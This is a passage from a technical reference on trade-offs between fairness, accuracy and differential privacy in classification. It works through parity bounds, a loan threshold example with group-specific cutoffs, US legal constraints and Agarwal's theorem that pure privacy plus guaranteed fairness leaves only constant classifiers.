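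Hiding sex reduces only the distance. On Adult, the network without an adversary was wrong about 19.5% of men and 8.0% of women, a difference of 11.5 points. The difference fell to 10.6 points at adversary weights of 1 and 5, then rose to 11.2 at a weight of 50. Zhao and Gordon describe the difference as gradually decreasing, which overstates a change of less than one point.

Another response is to give up parity and train for equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses two adversaries, one for people with positive labels and one for people with negative labels. If neither can predict a person's group from the representation, every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds. By the equalized-odds formula given earlier, such a classifier's parity gap is never larger than the base-rate gap. With a true positive rate of 90% and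 a false positive rate of 15%, the parity gap on Adult would be 14.8 points and the bound on joint error would fall to 4.9%. The bound reaches zero when prediction is perfect. Zhao and colleagues got better accuracy than earlier methods on balanced data. On an imbalanced dataset, only their algorithm equalized the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy.

### Total error and extra error

At a parity gap of 3.2 points, the overall error on Adult must be at least 0.327 × 16.5%, or 5.4%. The network that reached this gap had an error of 16.6%, compared with 15.7% without any attempt at parity. The bound is a minimum on total error, and an imperfect classifier may already exceed it. Enforcing parity can then change who gets the wrong predictions while adding few new ones.

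The lender from the start of this reference is in the same position. Its groups' base rates differ by 20 points, so its joint error under parity would have to be at least 20%. Its joint error is already 28%, so the theorem does not prove that parity would increase it. Parity may well increase it, but proving that would require another argument.

Parity sometimes adds no error, even when base rates differ. If a classifier for Adult knows only a person's sex, its best prediction is a low income for everyone, because both base rates are below 50%. It is wrong about 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, a joint error of 42.3%, and it already satisfies parity because it gives everyone the same prediction. By contrast, imposing parity on a perfect classifier would raise its overall error from zero to at least 6.4%.

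On Adult, exact parity requires an overall error of at least 6.4%, so the bound proves a loss of accuracy only for classifiers that would otherwise have a lower error. The network's error is 15.7%, so the bound does not prove a loss for it.

The minimum extra error that parity causes depends on how the probability of a positive label is distributed within each group. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities and people's group membership to estimate the lowest error at each parity gap.

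### Limits from the distribution, the algorithm and the model

Zhao and Gordon's bound comes from a difference in base rates. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, looks for limits that exist even when base rates are equal, and traces them to the data distribution, the learning algorithm and the class of models it can choose from. The three theorems measure unfairness with a ratio ε. For any subgroup of the population and any cost, such as the error rate, ε is the average cost outside the subgroup divided by the average cost inside it. Equal treatment means ε = 1, and ε = 0.5 means that the average cost is twice as high inside the subgroup as outside it.

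The parity gap is a difference between rates of positive predictions, while ε uses a ratio and can compare any cost. Than prefers the ratio because a small difference can hide a doubling of harm, as with error rates of 1% and 2%, and because the 80% test for hiring in the US is also a ratio. But a ratio can be large even when both costs are trivial. For example, error rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 give a ratio of 10.

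#### The distribution

Some subgroups are hard to predict even with the best possible rule. Let q be the subgroup's share of the population and c* its average cost under that rule. Than proves that the overall cost of any rule is at least ε · c* if ε is at most 1, and at least (1 − q) · ε · c* if ε is larger. When ε is at most 1, the overall cost is a weighted average of the subgroup's cost and ε times that cost, so it is at least ε times the subgroup's cost, which is at least c*.

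Suppose 10% of loan applicants have almost no credit history, and the best rule is wrong about 20% of them and about nobody else, for an overall error of 2%. A rule with equal error rates must have an overall error of at least 20%, because it has to add mistakes for the other 90% of applicants without becoming more accurate for anyone. If the error rate for the other 90% can be half the subgroup's (ε = 0.5), the minimum overall error falls to 11%, slightly above the 10% that the formula gives.

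If the best rule is wrong equally often inside and outside the subgroup, then ε = 1 and requiring equality does not increase error. Than's conclusion that any rule is either bad or unfair is therefore too strong.

The theorem also does not apply to demographic parity. Than includes parity in the framework by counting every positive prediction as a cost of 1. The lowest-cost rule then makes no positive predictions and has a cost of zero, but the theorem requires the lowest cost to be above zero. The theorem limits how equal the groups' error rates can be, so Zhao and Gordon's bound remains the relevant one for parity.

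#### The algorithm

An algorithm learns from a finite sample, so it may make errors even when a perfect rule exists. Than shows that for every algorithm and every sample size n, some distribution with a perfect rule gives an expected ratio of at least 1/4. One can be built by dividing the people outside the subgroup into at least 2n equally common types and choosing each type's label by a coin toss. A sample of n people covers at most half of the types. The algorithm can only guess the labels of the rest and gets half of them wrong on average, so its expected error outside the subgroup is at least 1/4. The ratio divides this error by the error inside the subgroup, which is at most 1, so the expected ratio is also at least 1/4.

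The figure of 1/4 is weaker evidence of unfairness than it may seem, since a ratio of 1 means equality. An algorithm that was wrong about a quarter of the people in each part of the population would be consistent with the theorem and treat both parts equally. The construction shows that error can be large when the sample is small relative to the variety of people, but not that the error must be unequal.

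Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. To keep the ratio from growing without limit, the theorem replaces the subgroup's cost with a floor c, between 0 and 1, whenever the cost is lower. The worst-case overall error is then at least (1 − q) · c/4, so if c shrinks only slowly as the sample grows, the bound does too. But the floor is part of how unfairness is measured and does not restrict the algorithm. The inequality holds for every c, so setting c = 1 gives a worst-case error of at least (1 − q)/4 for any sample size. That difficulty arises because the theorem assumes nothing about the data, and it would remain without a fairness requirement.

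#### The model class

The limit from the model class has the same formula as the limit from the distribution, except that c* is the subgroup's lowest cost under any model in the class. Suppose a lender can only approve applicants whose income exceeds a cutoff. In group B, seasonal workers with low recorded incomes often repay, so every cutoff misclassifies at least 15% of the group. Equal error rates would then require an overall error of at least 15%, even if a cutoff worked perfectly for group A and the lender had unlimited records.

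This limit is the easiest to relax. The lender can lower the minimum by adding a feature for seasonal work or using a more flexible model. Neither step changes the demographic parity bound, because the groups' base rates stay the same.

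## A loan threshold example: the smallest accuracy loss parity requires

The smallest accuracy loss that parity requires is the difference in error rate between the Bayes-optimal classifier and the fair Bayes-optimal classifier. The fair classifier sets a separate cutoff for each group and moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions. In the example below, it raises the error rate from 28.75% to 30%. Zhao and Gordon's bound does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose if its joint error already exceeds the bound.

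### Deriving the two cutoffs

Let η be the probability that an applicant repays, given the applicant's features and group. Approving the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η. The most accurate rule therefore approves everyone with η above 1/2. Approving an applicant instead of refusing reduces expected mistakes by 2η − 1, which is 0.8 at η = 0.9 but 0.1 at η = 0.55.

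Suppose this rule approves group A more often than group B, and let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of all applicants. Each extra approval in group A widens the parity gap by an amount proportional to 1/π_A, because one person makes up more of a small group than of a large one. Each extra approval in group B narrows the gap in proportion to 1/π_B. Now put a price τ on the gap. An approval in group A is worthwhile only if the accuracy it gains, 2η − 1, exceeds τ/π_A. An approval in group B earns a credit of τ/π_B, so it can be worthwhile even when it loses some accuracy. Solving for η gives the rule:

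- in group A, approve if η > 1/2 + τ/(2π_A);
- in group B, approve if η > 1/2 − τ/(2π_B).

Raising τ shrinks the gap, and the lender chooses the lowest τ that brings the gap down to α. No other rule with a gap of at most α is more accurate. The two cutoffs minimize the error plus τ times the gap, so any rule with a lower error must have a gap larger than α.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved this in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, using a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test at a given false-alarm rate. Their main theorem assumes that repayment probabilities vary continuously. If many applicants have exactly the cutoff probability, the lender may have to choose at random which of them to approve.

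Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, reached the same form by giving fairness a weight λ. If c is the cutoff without a fairness requirement, one group's cutoff rises to c + λ(1 − k) and the other's falls to c − λk, where k is a constant between 0 and 1.

A separate argument about pretrial detention, from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), shows why each group needs only one cutoff. Whatever share of each group a court detains, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in that group. Likewise, a lender that approves half of each group does best to approve the half most likely to repay.

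### A worked example

Suppose the two groups have equal numbers of applicants. Repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The base rates are the average repayment probabilities, 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of group A and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group B, so the parity gap is 25 percentage points. Its error rate in each group is 28.75%, the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η.

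The best cutoffs under parity are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so the lender approves half of each group. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so the shift τ/(2π) equals τ, which is 0.1. The error rises to 30% in both groups.

With 10,000 applicants, parity changes 1,250 decisions. The lender refuses 625 people in group A whose repayment probabilities lie between 0.5 and 0.6. About 344 of them would have repaid and 281 would have defaulted, so refusing them adds about 63 mistakes. Approving 625 people in group B with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 adds about 63 more. In total, parity adds 125 mistakes, which raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points.

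The lender could also reach parity by moving only one cutoff. Raising group A's to 0.7 would approve 37.5% of each group, but it would lower accuracy by 2.5 points, twice the loss from moving both cutoffs. Small shifts lose little accuracy because applicants near 0.5 are almost as likely to default as to repay. Once group A's cutoff reaches 0.6, refusing the next applicant adds 0.2 expected mistakes, while approving someone in group B just below 0.5 adds almost none.

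### The cost at each allowed gap

If the lender moves each cutoff by s, the parity gap is 0.25 − 2.5s and the extra error is 1.25s². The lowest extra error for an allowed gap α is therefore 0.2 × (0.25 − α)².

| Allowed gap α | Cutoff in A | Cutoff in B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.75% |
| 20 points | 0.52 | 0.48 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 28.80% |
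| 15 points | 0.54 | 0.46 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 28.95% |
| 10 points | 0.56 | 0.44 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 29.20% |
| 5 points | 0.58 | 0.42 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.00% |

Reducing the gap from 25 to 20 points raises error by 0.05 points, and reducing it from 5 points to zero raises error by 0.45 points, nine times as much. Zeng and colleagues proved that this curve is convex for any distribution, so each further reduction of the same size adds at least as much error as the last. The slope of the curve is τ, which is 0.1 at exact parity, so if a regulator tolerated a gap of one point, the lender's error would be about 0.1 points lower.

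The 80% test from US hiring law is looser than parity. In this example, the most accurate way to pass it uses cutoffs of about 0.55 and 0.44, which add 0.38 points of error and leave a gap of 11 points.

### Group size and the cost of a default

When group sizes differ, the smaller group's cutoff moves further, because moving it affects fewer people. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) turns this into a practical method called FairBayes. The method first estimates each applicant's repayment probability with any standard learning algorithm, then searches for the τ that reduces the gap to the chosen level. The search is quick because the difference between the groups' approval rates never rises as τ increases.

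Suppose group A makes up 80% of the applicants in the example and group B 20%. The cutoffs for A and B must shift in the ratio 1 to 4, so the cutoffs for parity are 0.54 for A and 0.34 for B, and the lender approves 57.5% of each group. Overall error rises by only 0.8 points, but it rises by 3.2 points in group B and 0.2 in group A. The lender now approves people in group B whose chance of repaying is as low as 34%.

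A lender usually loses more from a default than it gains from a repaid loan, so the break-even probability replaces 1/2 in the formula, as Zeng and colleagues show. With the 82% break-even rate from Hardt and colleagues' credit data and equal group sizes, the most profitable rule in the example approves 22.5% of group A and nobody in group B. The best rule under parity approves 10% of each group, with cutoffs of 0.92 for A and 0.72 for B. It earns only about 40% as much profit, so a small loss of accuracy can come with a large loss of profit.

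### Different base rates without a cost, and a cost without different base rates

The Adult classifier that used only a person's sex satisfied parity without losing accuracy because it gave everyone the same prediction. A rule that approves some applicants and rejects others can also do this, even when base rates differ. Suppose half of group A has a repayment probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, while half of group B has 0.7 and the other half 0.1. The base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, as before. The most accurate rule approves the half of each group that is more likely to repay, so it already satisfies parity.

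Parity can also reduce accuracy when base rates are equal. Suppose 80% of group A has a 0.6 probability of repaying and the rest 0.1, while 20% of group B has a 0.9 probability and the rest 0.4. Both base rates are 0.5, so a perfect classifier would satisfy parity. But the most accurate rule that uses these probabilities approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. To equalize approval rates, the lender can refuse a random three-quarters of the group A applicants whose probability is 0.6. If the groups are the same size, the overall error rises from 34% to 40%.

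Parity reduces accuracy only when the most accurate rule has a gap in approval rates larger than α. That gap depends on the share of each group above the cutoff, which the base rate does not determine. Menon and Williamson trace the accuracy loss to how closely the features that predict the label also predict the group. If the two predictions are only weakly related, a lender can set α quite low before it loses any accuracy.

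### When the labels are biased

These calculations count mistakes against recorded repayments. If the records are biased, a rule that looks less accurate may make fewer real mistakes.

Suppose the records omit some of group B's repayments, so that everyone in group B is 20 points more likely to repay than recorded. The two groups then have the same distribution of true repayment probabilities. A cutoff of 0.5 on the recorded probability is a cutoff of 0.7 on the true probability for group B, and the lender's true error is 31.25%, compared with 30% under the parity rule. Parity therefore lowers the true error by 1.25 points, although it appears from the records to raise the error by the same amount.

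Whether parity lowers the true error depends on the size of the bias in the records. If the records understate group B's repayment probabilities by b, the parity rule has the lower true error only when b is more than 10 points, half the difference in base rates. If the records are accurate, parity makes the lender approve people who are more likely to default than to repay. The lender cannot tell from parity alone which case applies.

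Lenders find the size of the bias hard to measure. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, note that repayment can take years to observe, even for approved applicants. The bias may also run the other way. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large US online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups. A lender that held Black applicants to a higher standard would normally earn more on its loans to them. But the audit covers only loans the lender made, so it cannot show how profitable loans to refused applicants would have been.

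### Models that are not the best possible

The example compares two ideal rules. A real model learns from limited data and is usually less accurate than the best rule with the same parity gap, so improving it could narrow the gap without reducing accuracy. For example, if the lender's model had a 32% error rate and a 25-point gap, applying the cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 to the true probabilities would reduce both.

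This possibility matters in practice under US law. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains that an employer that has justified a disparity can still lose the case if the plaintiff proves that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the business need equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives almost always exist when an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that companies should have a duty to look for them.

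Laufer and colleagues proved a result that seems to support this. They measure a classifier's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. An alternative with no parity gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the original utility is at most

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative labels. In the example with equal groups and λ = 1, the limit is 0.8 and the most accurate rule has a utility of 0.425, so an alternative exists.

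But no rule that uses the applicants' repayment probabilities can achieve parity without losing accuracy, as the derivation of the cutoffs showed. The two results are compatible because Laufer and colleagues' alternative may use the true labels, which the lender does not know when it decides on a loan. They caution that such alternatives are not always available or easy to find. Their theorem refutes the argument that different base rates make a disparity unavoidable, but it does not show that a lender can train a better model.

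To test what simple searches can find, they trained 10,000 versions of a model by changing the random seed or resampling the training data. They then drew up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and tested it on another. The table gives the average changes on the Adult dataset, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant.

| Model and search | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) |
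|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5* | −1.1 |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7* | −1.9* |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6* | +1.3* |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0* | +1.2* |

Only the random forest improved on both measures, and its gap shrank by no more than one point. The searches found no significant reduction on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people where the gap was already small. Random variation between models can reduce the gap without lowering accuracy, but only slightly.

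Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. They start from the most accurate predictions and make the changes that lower accuracy least, so their search moves both groups' cutoffs, as in the loan example. They estimated that removing the parity gap entirely would lower accuracy by less than half a point on German Credit and on Health, a dataset of 184,308 records, and by slightly over two points on Adult. Models they drew at random from the same set were far less fair than the fairest one, so finding the fairest models takes a deliberate search.

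These accuracy losses are small but not zero, because Dai and colleagues start from their estimate of the best rule. They also measure accuracy using estimated probabilities, and their set includes rules that ordinary training might never produce. The figure for Adult is plausible next to Zhao and Gordon's network, which lost 0.9 points of accuracy when it removed 83% of its gap, since removing the last part of a gap reduces accuracy the most.

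Whether a small loss matters depends on what counts as equally good. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), institutions often accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the original model. The parity rule in the loan example loses 1.25 points, so it could qualify under that standard. Many industry participants interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) said their firms look for a less discriminatory model when tests show a disparity. They also said they lacked clear guidance from regulators on how to run those tests.

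An outsider who wants to prove that a better model exists usually lacks the company's data and computing power. Cen and colleagues propose using as few as seven small models to estimate the frontier, the lowest loss possible at each parity gap, and then extrapolating to the size of the disputed model. They have tested the method only on synthetic data.

If several lenders train a model together, the average accuracy loss can hide a large loss at one lender. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) therefore distinguishes models that are nearly as accurate on average from those that are nearly as accurate for each client, or for a chosen share of clients. In the example with groups of 80% and 20%, parity lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 points, but a bank that served only group B would lose 3.2 points.

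### Using group membership in the decision

Even if the accuracy loss is acceptable, separate cutoffs make the lender in the example refuse an applicant in group A with a 55% chance of repaying and approve one in group B with a 45% chance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard, which is also a form of equality. A defender of parity can answer that applicants with the same recorded probability of repaying may not have the same true probability, but the defender would need evidence that the records are biased.

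US law is a serious obstacle to setting separate cutoffs by race. As *The Fair Lending Model* explains, lenders may not base decisions on protected characteristics such as race, so these cutoffs risk being disparate treatment. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) compares them to the points that the University of Michigan added to minority applicants' admission scores, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). In 2023, the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions more broadly. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars still disagree about how far a developer may use protected data to reduce a disparity.

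One response is to use group data in training but not in decisions. Zeng and colleagues and Menon and Williamson derive the best rule for this case. Let q be the probability that an applicant belongs to group A, given the features. With groups of equal size, the cutoff becomes

1/2 + τ(2q − 1).

The cutoff stays at its ordinary value for an applicant whose features give no information about group membership (q = 1/2), and it rises by almost the full shift for one whose features clearly indicate group A.

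Parity can reduce accuracy much more when the lender cannot use group membership. Suppose the only feature in the loan example is a credit score equal to the repayment probability. Scores from 0.2 to 0.8 are equally common in both groups, so decisions about them affect both approval rates equally and cannot change the gap. Only group A has scores above 0.8, and only group B has scores below 0.2. The way to reach parity with the fewest errors is to refuse applicants with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and approve those between 0.1 and 0.2. The error rises from 28.75% to 37.5%, an increase seven times as large as with separate cutoffs. This rule also refuses an applicant with a score of 0.85 while approving one with a score of 0.55.

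Features that reveal more about group membership would reduce the accuracy loss, because the rule could approximate separate cutoffs for each group. But a lender that sets cutoffs by race inferred from neighbourhood is open to the same legal objection as one that uses race directly. A safer method is to train many models without group data and use that data only to choose among them, as Laufer and colleagues did. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the gap by less than five points.

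## Agarwal's theorem: pure privacy and guaranteed fairness leave only constant classifiers

In the loan threshold example, the lender knew each applicant's chance of repaying, and exact parity raised its error rate by only 1.25 percentage points. A real lender has to learn its rule from past records and may have to keep those records private. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* proves that if an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy and always produces a fair classifier, it can produce only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same decision. In the loan example, approving everyone and refusing everyone both have an error rate of 50%, compared with 30% for the best rule under parity.

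The short proof depends on outcomes too improbable for any lender ever to see. Algorithms that allow a tiny chance of failure can be private, nearly fair and accurate, but they need more data.

### An error in the earlier proof

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) stated a weaker version of the theorem in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*. They claimed that no algorithm can satisfy both pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity and still be more accurate than a constant classifier.

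The proof by Cummings and colleagues takes a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on one population and alters the population slightly, intending to make the classifier unfair. Privacy forces the algorithm to keep producing this classifier with positive probability, so the algorithm would sometimes be unfair. Agarwal found that the classifier is still fair after the alteration. Cummings and colleagues calculated the two groups' true positive rates as slightly below and slightly above 1/4, but both rates are 1. Agarwal traced the mistake to conditional probabilities. A true positive rate is a share of the positive people in one group, not of the whole population.

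Agarwal thought the claim was right but saw no way to repair the argument, and so proved a stronger theorem using a different argument. The theorem covers demographic parity and equalized odds as well as equal opportunity, and it holds even if the classifier only has to be approximately fair.

### Agarwal's proof

Let M be an algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a classifier h, which decides from a person's features and group. Agarwal treats the whole population as the dataset, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result. The same argument works for a finite dataset. M must be private, and the classifier it returns must be approximately fair on whatever population M is given.

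Suppose M has a positive probability of returning h from dataset D, and let D′ differ from D in one record. Pure differential privacy requires

Pr[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = h].

The probability on the left is positive, so the one on the right must be too, and M can also return h from D′. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, and the same reasoning applies to each change. So if M can return h from one dataset, it can return h from every dataset. Since M never returns an unfair classifier, h must be fair on every possible population.

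Only a constant classifier passes that test. If h is not constant, it approves one person and refuses another. If both belong to the same group, anyone in the other group gets a different decision from one of them. Either way, there are two people in different groups with different decisions. Suppose h refuses the one in group A and approves the one in group B.

A population of 1,000 could contain 500 people with the same features as the refused person in group A and 500 with the same features as the approved person in group B. Suppose that 499 people in group A would repay and one would default, while in group B 499 would default and one would repay. Since h refuses all of group A and approves all of group B, the parity gap is 100 percentage points. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 0% in group A and 100% in group B. Even a regulator who tolerated a gap of 50 points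 would find h unfair. If h approves the person in group A, the same construction works with the groups exchanged.

The fair rule in the loan example also fails this way. Its cutoffs are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, so if every applicant had a repayment probability of 0.5, it would refuse everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B.

Agarwal's proof considers one classifier at a time. This is not enough if M adds continuous noise to a model's parameters, because each classifier then has probability zero. Considering sets of classifiers instead solves the problem. The set of classifiers that are unfair on a given population has probability zero there, and therefore on every other dataset. If people's features can take only finitely many values, finitely many populations like the one above are enough to rule out every non-constant classifier.

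Under the theorem, the lender can still use its records to learn whether approving everyone or refusing everyone is the better policy. A classifier that makes random decisions can also be slightly more accurate than a constant one while keeping the parity gap small. In the loan example, a lender could approve a random 5% of applicants whose repayment probability is above one-half and refuse everyone else. This rule's parity gap could never exceed 5 points on any population, but its error rate would be 48.9%, barely better than the 50% of a constant rule.

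### Why the guarantee is fragile

The proof requires the probability of returning h to be above zero on every dataset, however small it is. At ε = 1, changing one record can divide that probability by e, or about 2.7. If two datasets differ in 1,000 records and M almost always returns h from the first, it may return h from the second with a probability of e^−1000, or about 5 × 10^−435. In practice, a lender training on the second dataset would almost certainly never see h.

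#### Fairness with high probability

Suppose the lender promises a fair classifier with probability 1 − β rather than with certainty. If M returns unfair classifiers from D′ with probability at most β, it can return those same classifiers from D with probability up to e^(kε) · β, where k is the number of records that differ. For β = 5%, ε = 1 and k = 1,000, this limit is far larger than 1, so it does not constrain the probability.

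The limit matters only when privacy is extremely strict. At ε = 0.001 the factor is e, about 2.7, so M could return those classifiers from D at most 13.6% of the time, even if they were the best and fairest ones for D. Replacing all 1,000 records can change any outcome's probability by at most this same factor, so M could learn little from the records even without a fairness requirement.

Suppose a lender counts how many of 1,000 group B applicants a rule would approve and adds Laplace noise with ε = 1. The noisy count is off by more than 50 people, or 5 percentage points of the approval rate, with probability e^−50, about one in 5 × 10^21. Under Agarwal's theorem, this lender is not guaranteed to be fair, but the chance of such a large error is too small to matter in practice.

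#### A small δ

When δ is above zero, the argument along the chain of datasets fails, because M can return a given classifier with positive probability on one dataset and zero probability on the next. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, M can return a given classifier half the time on one dataset and never on another that differs in as few as 14 records.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, criticize both earlier results for relying on pure privacy, which practitioners rarely use, and on algorithms that are always fair. Some conflict remains even when a small δ is allowed. They consider data with a few large subpopulations and very many tiny ones. For ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, they prove that a private algorithm can have an overall error of at most 2.5% while its error on the tiny subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. This algorithm makes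 no mistakes on subpopulations that appear more than once in the data, but privacy prevents it from relying on a single record. The theorem concerns accuracy, not approval rates, so it does not imply a parity gap.

#### No restriction on the population

A lender would not meet Agarwal's unfair population, in which everyone in a group has identical features. Agarwal leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for more realistic populations. Than's theorem about learning algorithms has a similar weakness, because it also allows the worst possible distribution for the algorithm.

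For demographic parity, the theorem's conclusion no longer holds under a natural restriction on which data are private. Suppose the distribution of credit scores in each group is public and only the repayment records are private. Parity depends on decisions and not on repayment, so the lender can list rules that satisfy it exactly without looking at any private data. For example, it could list 11 rules that approve the top 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each group by score.

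The lender can then choose among the rules with the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's performance on the data. This satisfies pure differential privacy, and every rule it could pick is fair. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen rule's error on those records is within 0.11 percentage points of the lowest among the 11. In the loan example, the best of the 11 rules approves half of each group, which is the optimal rule under parity. The same method would not work for equal opportunity, because the lender needs the private repayment records to know which rules satisfy it.

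Khalili, Zhang and colleagues found another exception, for an employer or college that can select only a fixed number of applicants (*Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems*, 2020). An existing model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the exponential mechanism selects one applicant at random, with higher scores giving a higher chance of selection. Under certain conditions, qualified applicants in both groups have exactly the same chance of selection, and the choice is more accurate than if every applicant had an equal chance.

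For example, suppose qualified applicants in group A have higher average scores, but qualified applicants in group B more often have the highest score. When ε is small, the mechanism responds mainly to average scores and favors group A. When ε is large, it nearly always selects the top scorer and favors group B. At some value in between, qualified applicants in both groups are equally likely to be selected.

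This does not contradict Agarwal, because Khalili and colleagues assume a known population and average their fairness measure over random pools of applicants. Their privacy guarantee also covers applicants' features, not the records used to train the model. The selection is less accurate than taking the top scorer. At ε = 1, an applicant with a score of 1 is only 1.65 times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0.

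### What private and nearly fair algorithms cost

After their impossibility result, Cummings and colleagues proved that a private algorithm can learn an accurate classifier that is approximately fair with high probability, and gave an efficient algorithm that does so. This is compatible with Agarwal's theorem, which also concerns approximate fairness, because Agarwal requires the classifier to be fair every time the algorithm runs.

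Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two algorithms for equalized odds and noted that their techniques also apply to demographic parity. One algorithm avoids the impossibility result because δ is above zero. The other has δ = 0 and avoids it because its fairness guarantee can fail with a small probability β. Agarwal and *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) both incorrectly give the first explanation for both algorithms.

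#### Correcting a finished classifier

The algorithm with δ = 0 starts from a classifier trained without group membership. It counts the training records with each combination of prediction, group and label (eight counts for two groups) and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count. It then uses the noisy counts to calculate how often to approve people with each combination of original prediction and group, minimizing error while keeping the groups' true and false positive rates nearly equal.

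This algorithm protects only the group membership in each record. That restriction alone would not avoid Agarwal's argument. If a rule uses only income and approves some applicants but refuses others, changing the applicants' group labels one at a time can put everyone it approves in one group and everyone it refuses in the other.

Jagielski and colleagues prove limits on how much the noise can increase error and the gap between groups. The table applies their formulas to the lender from the start of this reference, with ε = 1 and a 5% chance that the limits don't hold. Group B's repayers are the smallest combination of group and label and make up 13.3% of all records.

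| Training records | Largest extra error (points) | Largest extra gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

These are worst-case limits, and typical losses should be much smaller because the noise changes each count by only two people on average. The lender's original 300 records are too few for the formulas to guarantee anything useful. The limit on the gap depends on the smallest combination of group and label, because the same noise distorts a small count proportionally more.

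The extra error is measured against the same correction without privacy, which may itself be less accurate than the best fair classifier. The lender must also use group membership in each decision, which raises the legal problem of separate cutoffs.

#### Training for fairness and privacy together

The algorithm with δ above zero can avoid using group membership in decisions, and its accuracy is comparable to that of the best fair classifier. It works as a repeated game in which a "learner" chooses a classifier each round, and an "auditor" measures how unfair it is and raises the penalty for unfairness. The auditor adds Laplace noise to its measurements, and the learner uses the exponential mechanism.

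Each private step uses some of the privacy allowance. If δ were zero, an algorithm with 10,000 such steps and a total ε of 1 could use an ε of only 0.0001 per step. With δ at one in ten million, a standard theorem on combining private steps allows about 0.0009, so each step needs roughly a ninth of the noise.

The loss of accuracy is still greater than with the simpler correction. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the bound on the extra error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so ten times as many records reduce it by a factor of about three.

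A further trade-off appears only when the algorithm must be private, fair and accurate together. The designer has to cap the penalty for unfairness, and a higher cap lowers the limit on unfairness but raises the limit on error. More rounds would reduce the error again if privacy were not required, but a private algorithm has to add more noise when it runs for more rounds. Jagielski and colleagues show that this trade-off disappears if the classifier can use group membership and has to equalize only false positive rates.

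They also give an example of why ignoring group membership makes privacy harder. With a tolerance of one point, a single record can change the lowest achievable fair error roughly 100 times as much when the classifier cannot use group membership, so an algorithm that reported this error privately would need correspondingly more noise.

Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on the Communities and Crime dataset, using about 2,000 records of US communities to predict which have a high rate of violent crime. The simpler correction achieved good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy, but the game did not. They calculate that with ten copies of the data, or about 20,000 records, the game would give the same accuracy and fairness at a meaningful ε. This is an extrapolation, since copies contain no new information.

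More data also helps in other settings. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves that a private model's fairness approaches that of the same model trained without privacy as the number of records grows. For demographic parity, *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) provides an algorithm with explicit error bounds under (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

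### Constant classifiers without privacy

Even without a privacy requirement, fairness can rule out every classifier that is more accurate than a constant one. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) constructed populations where exact equal opportunity has this effect, in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*. The table restates one of their examples with 800 loan applicants.

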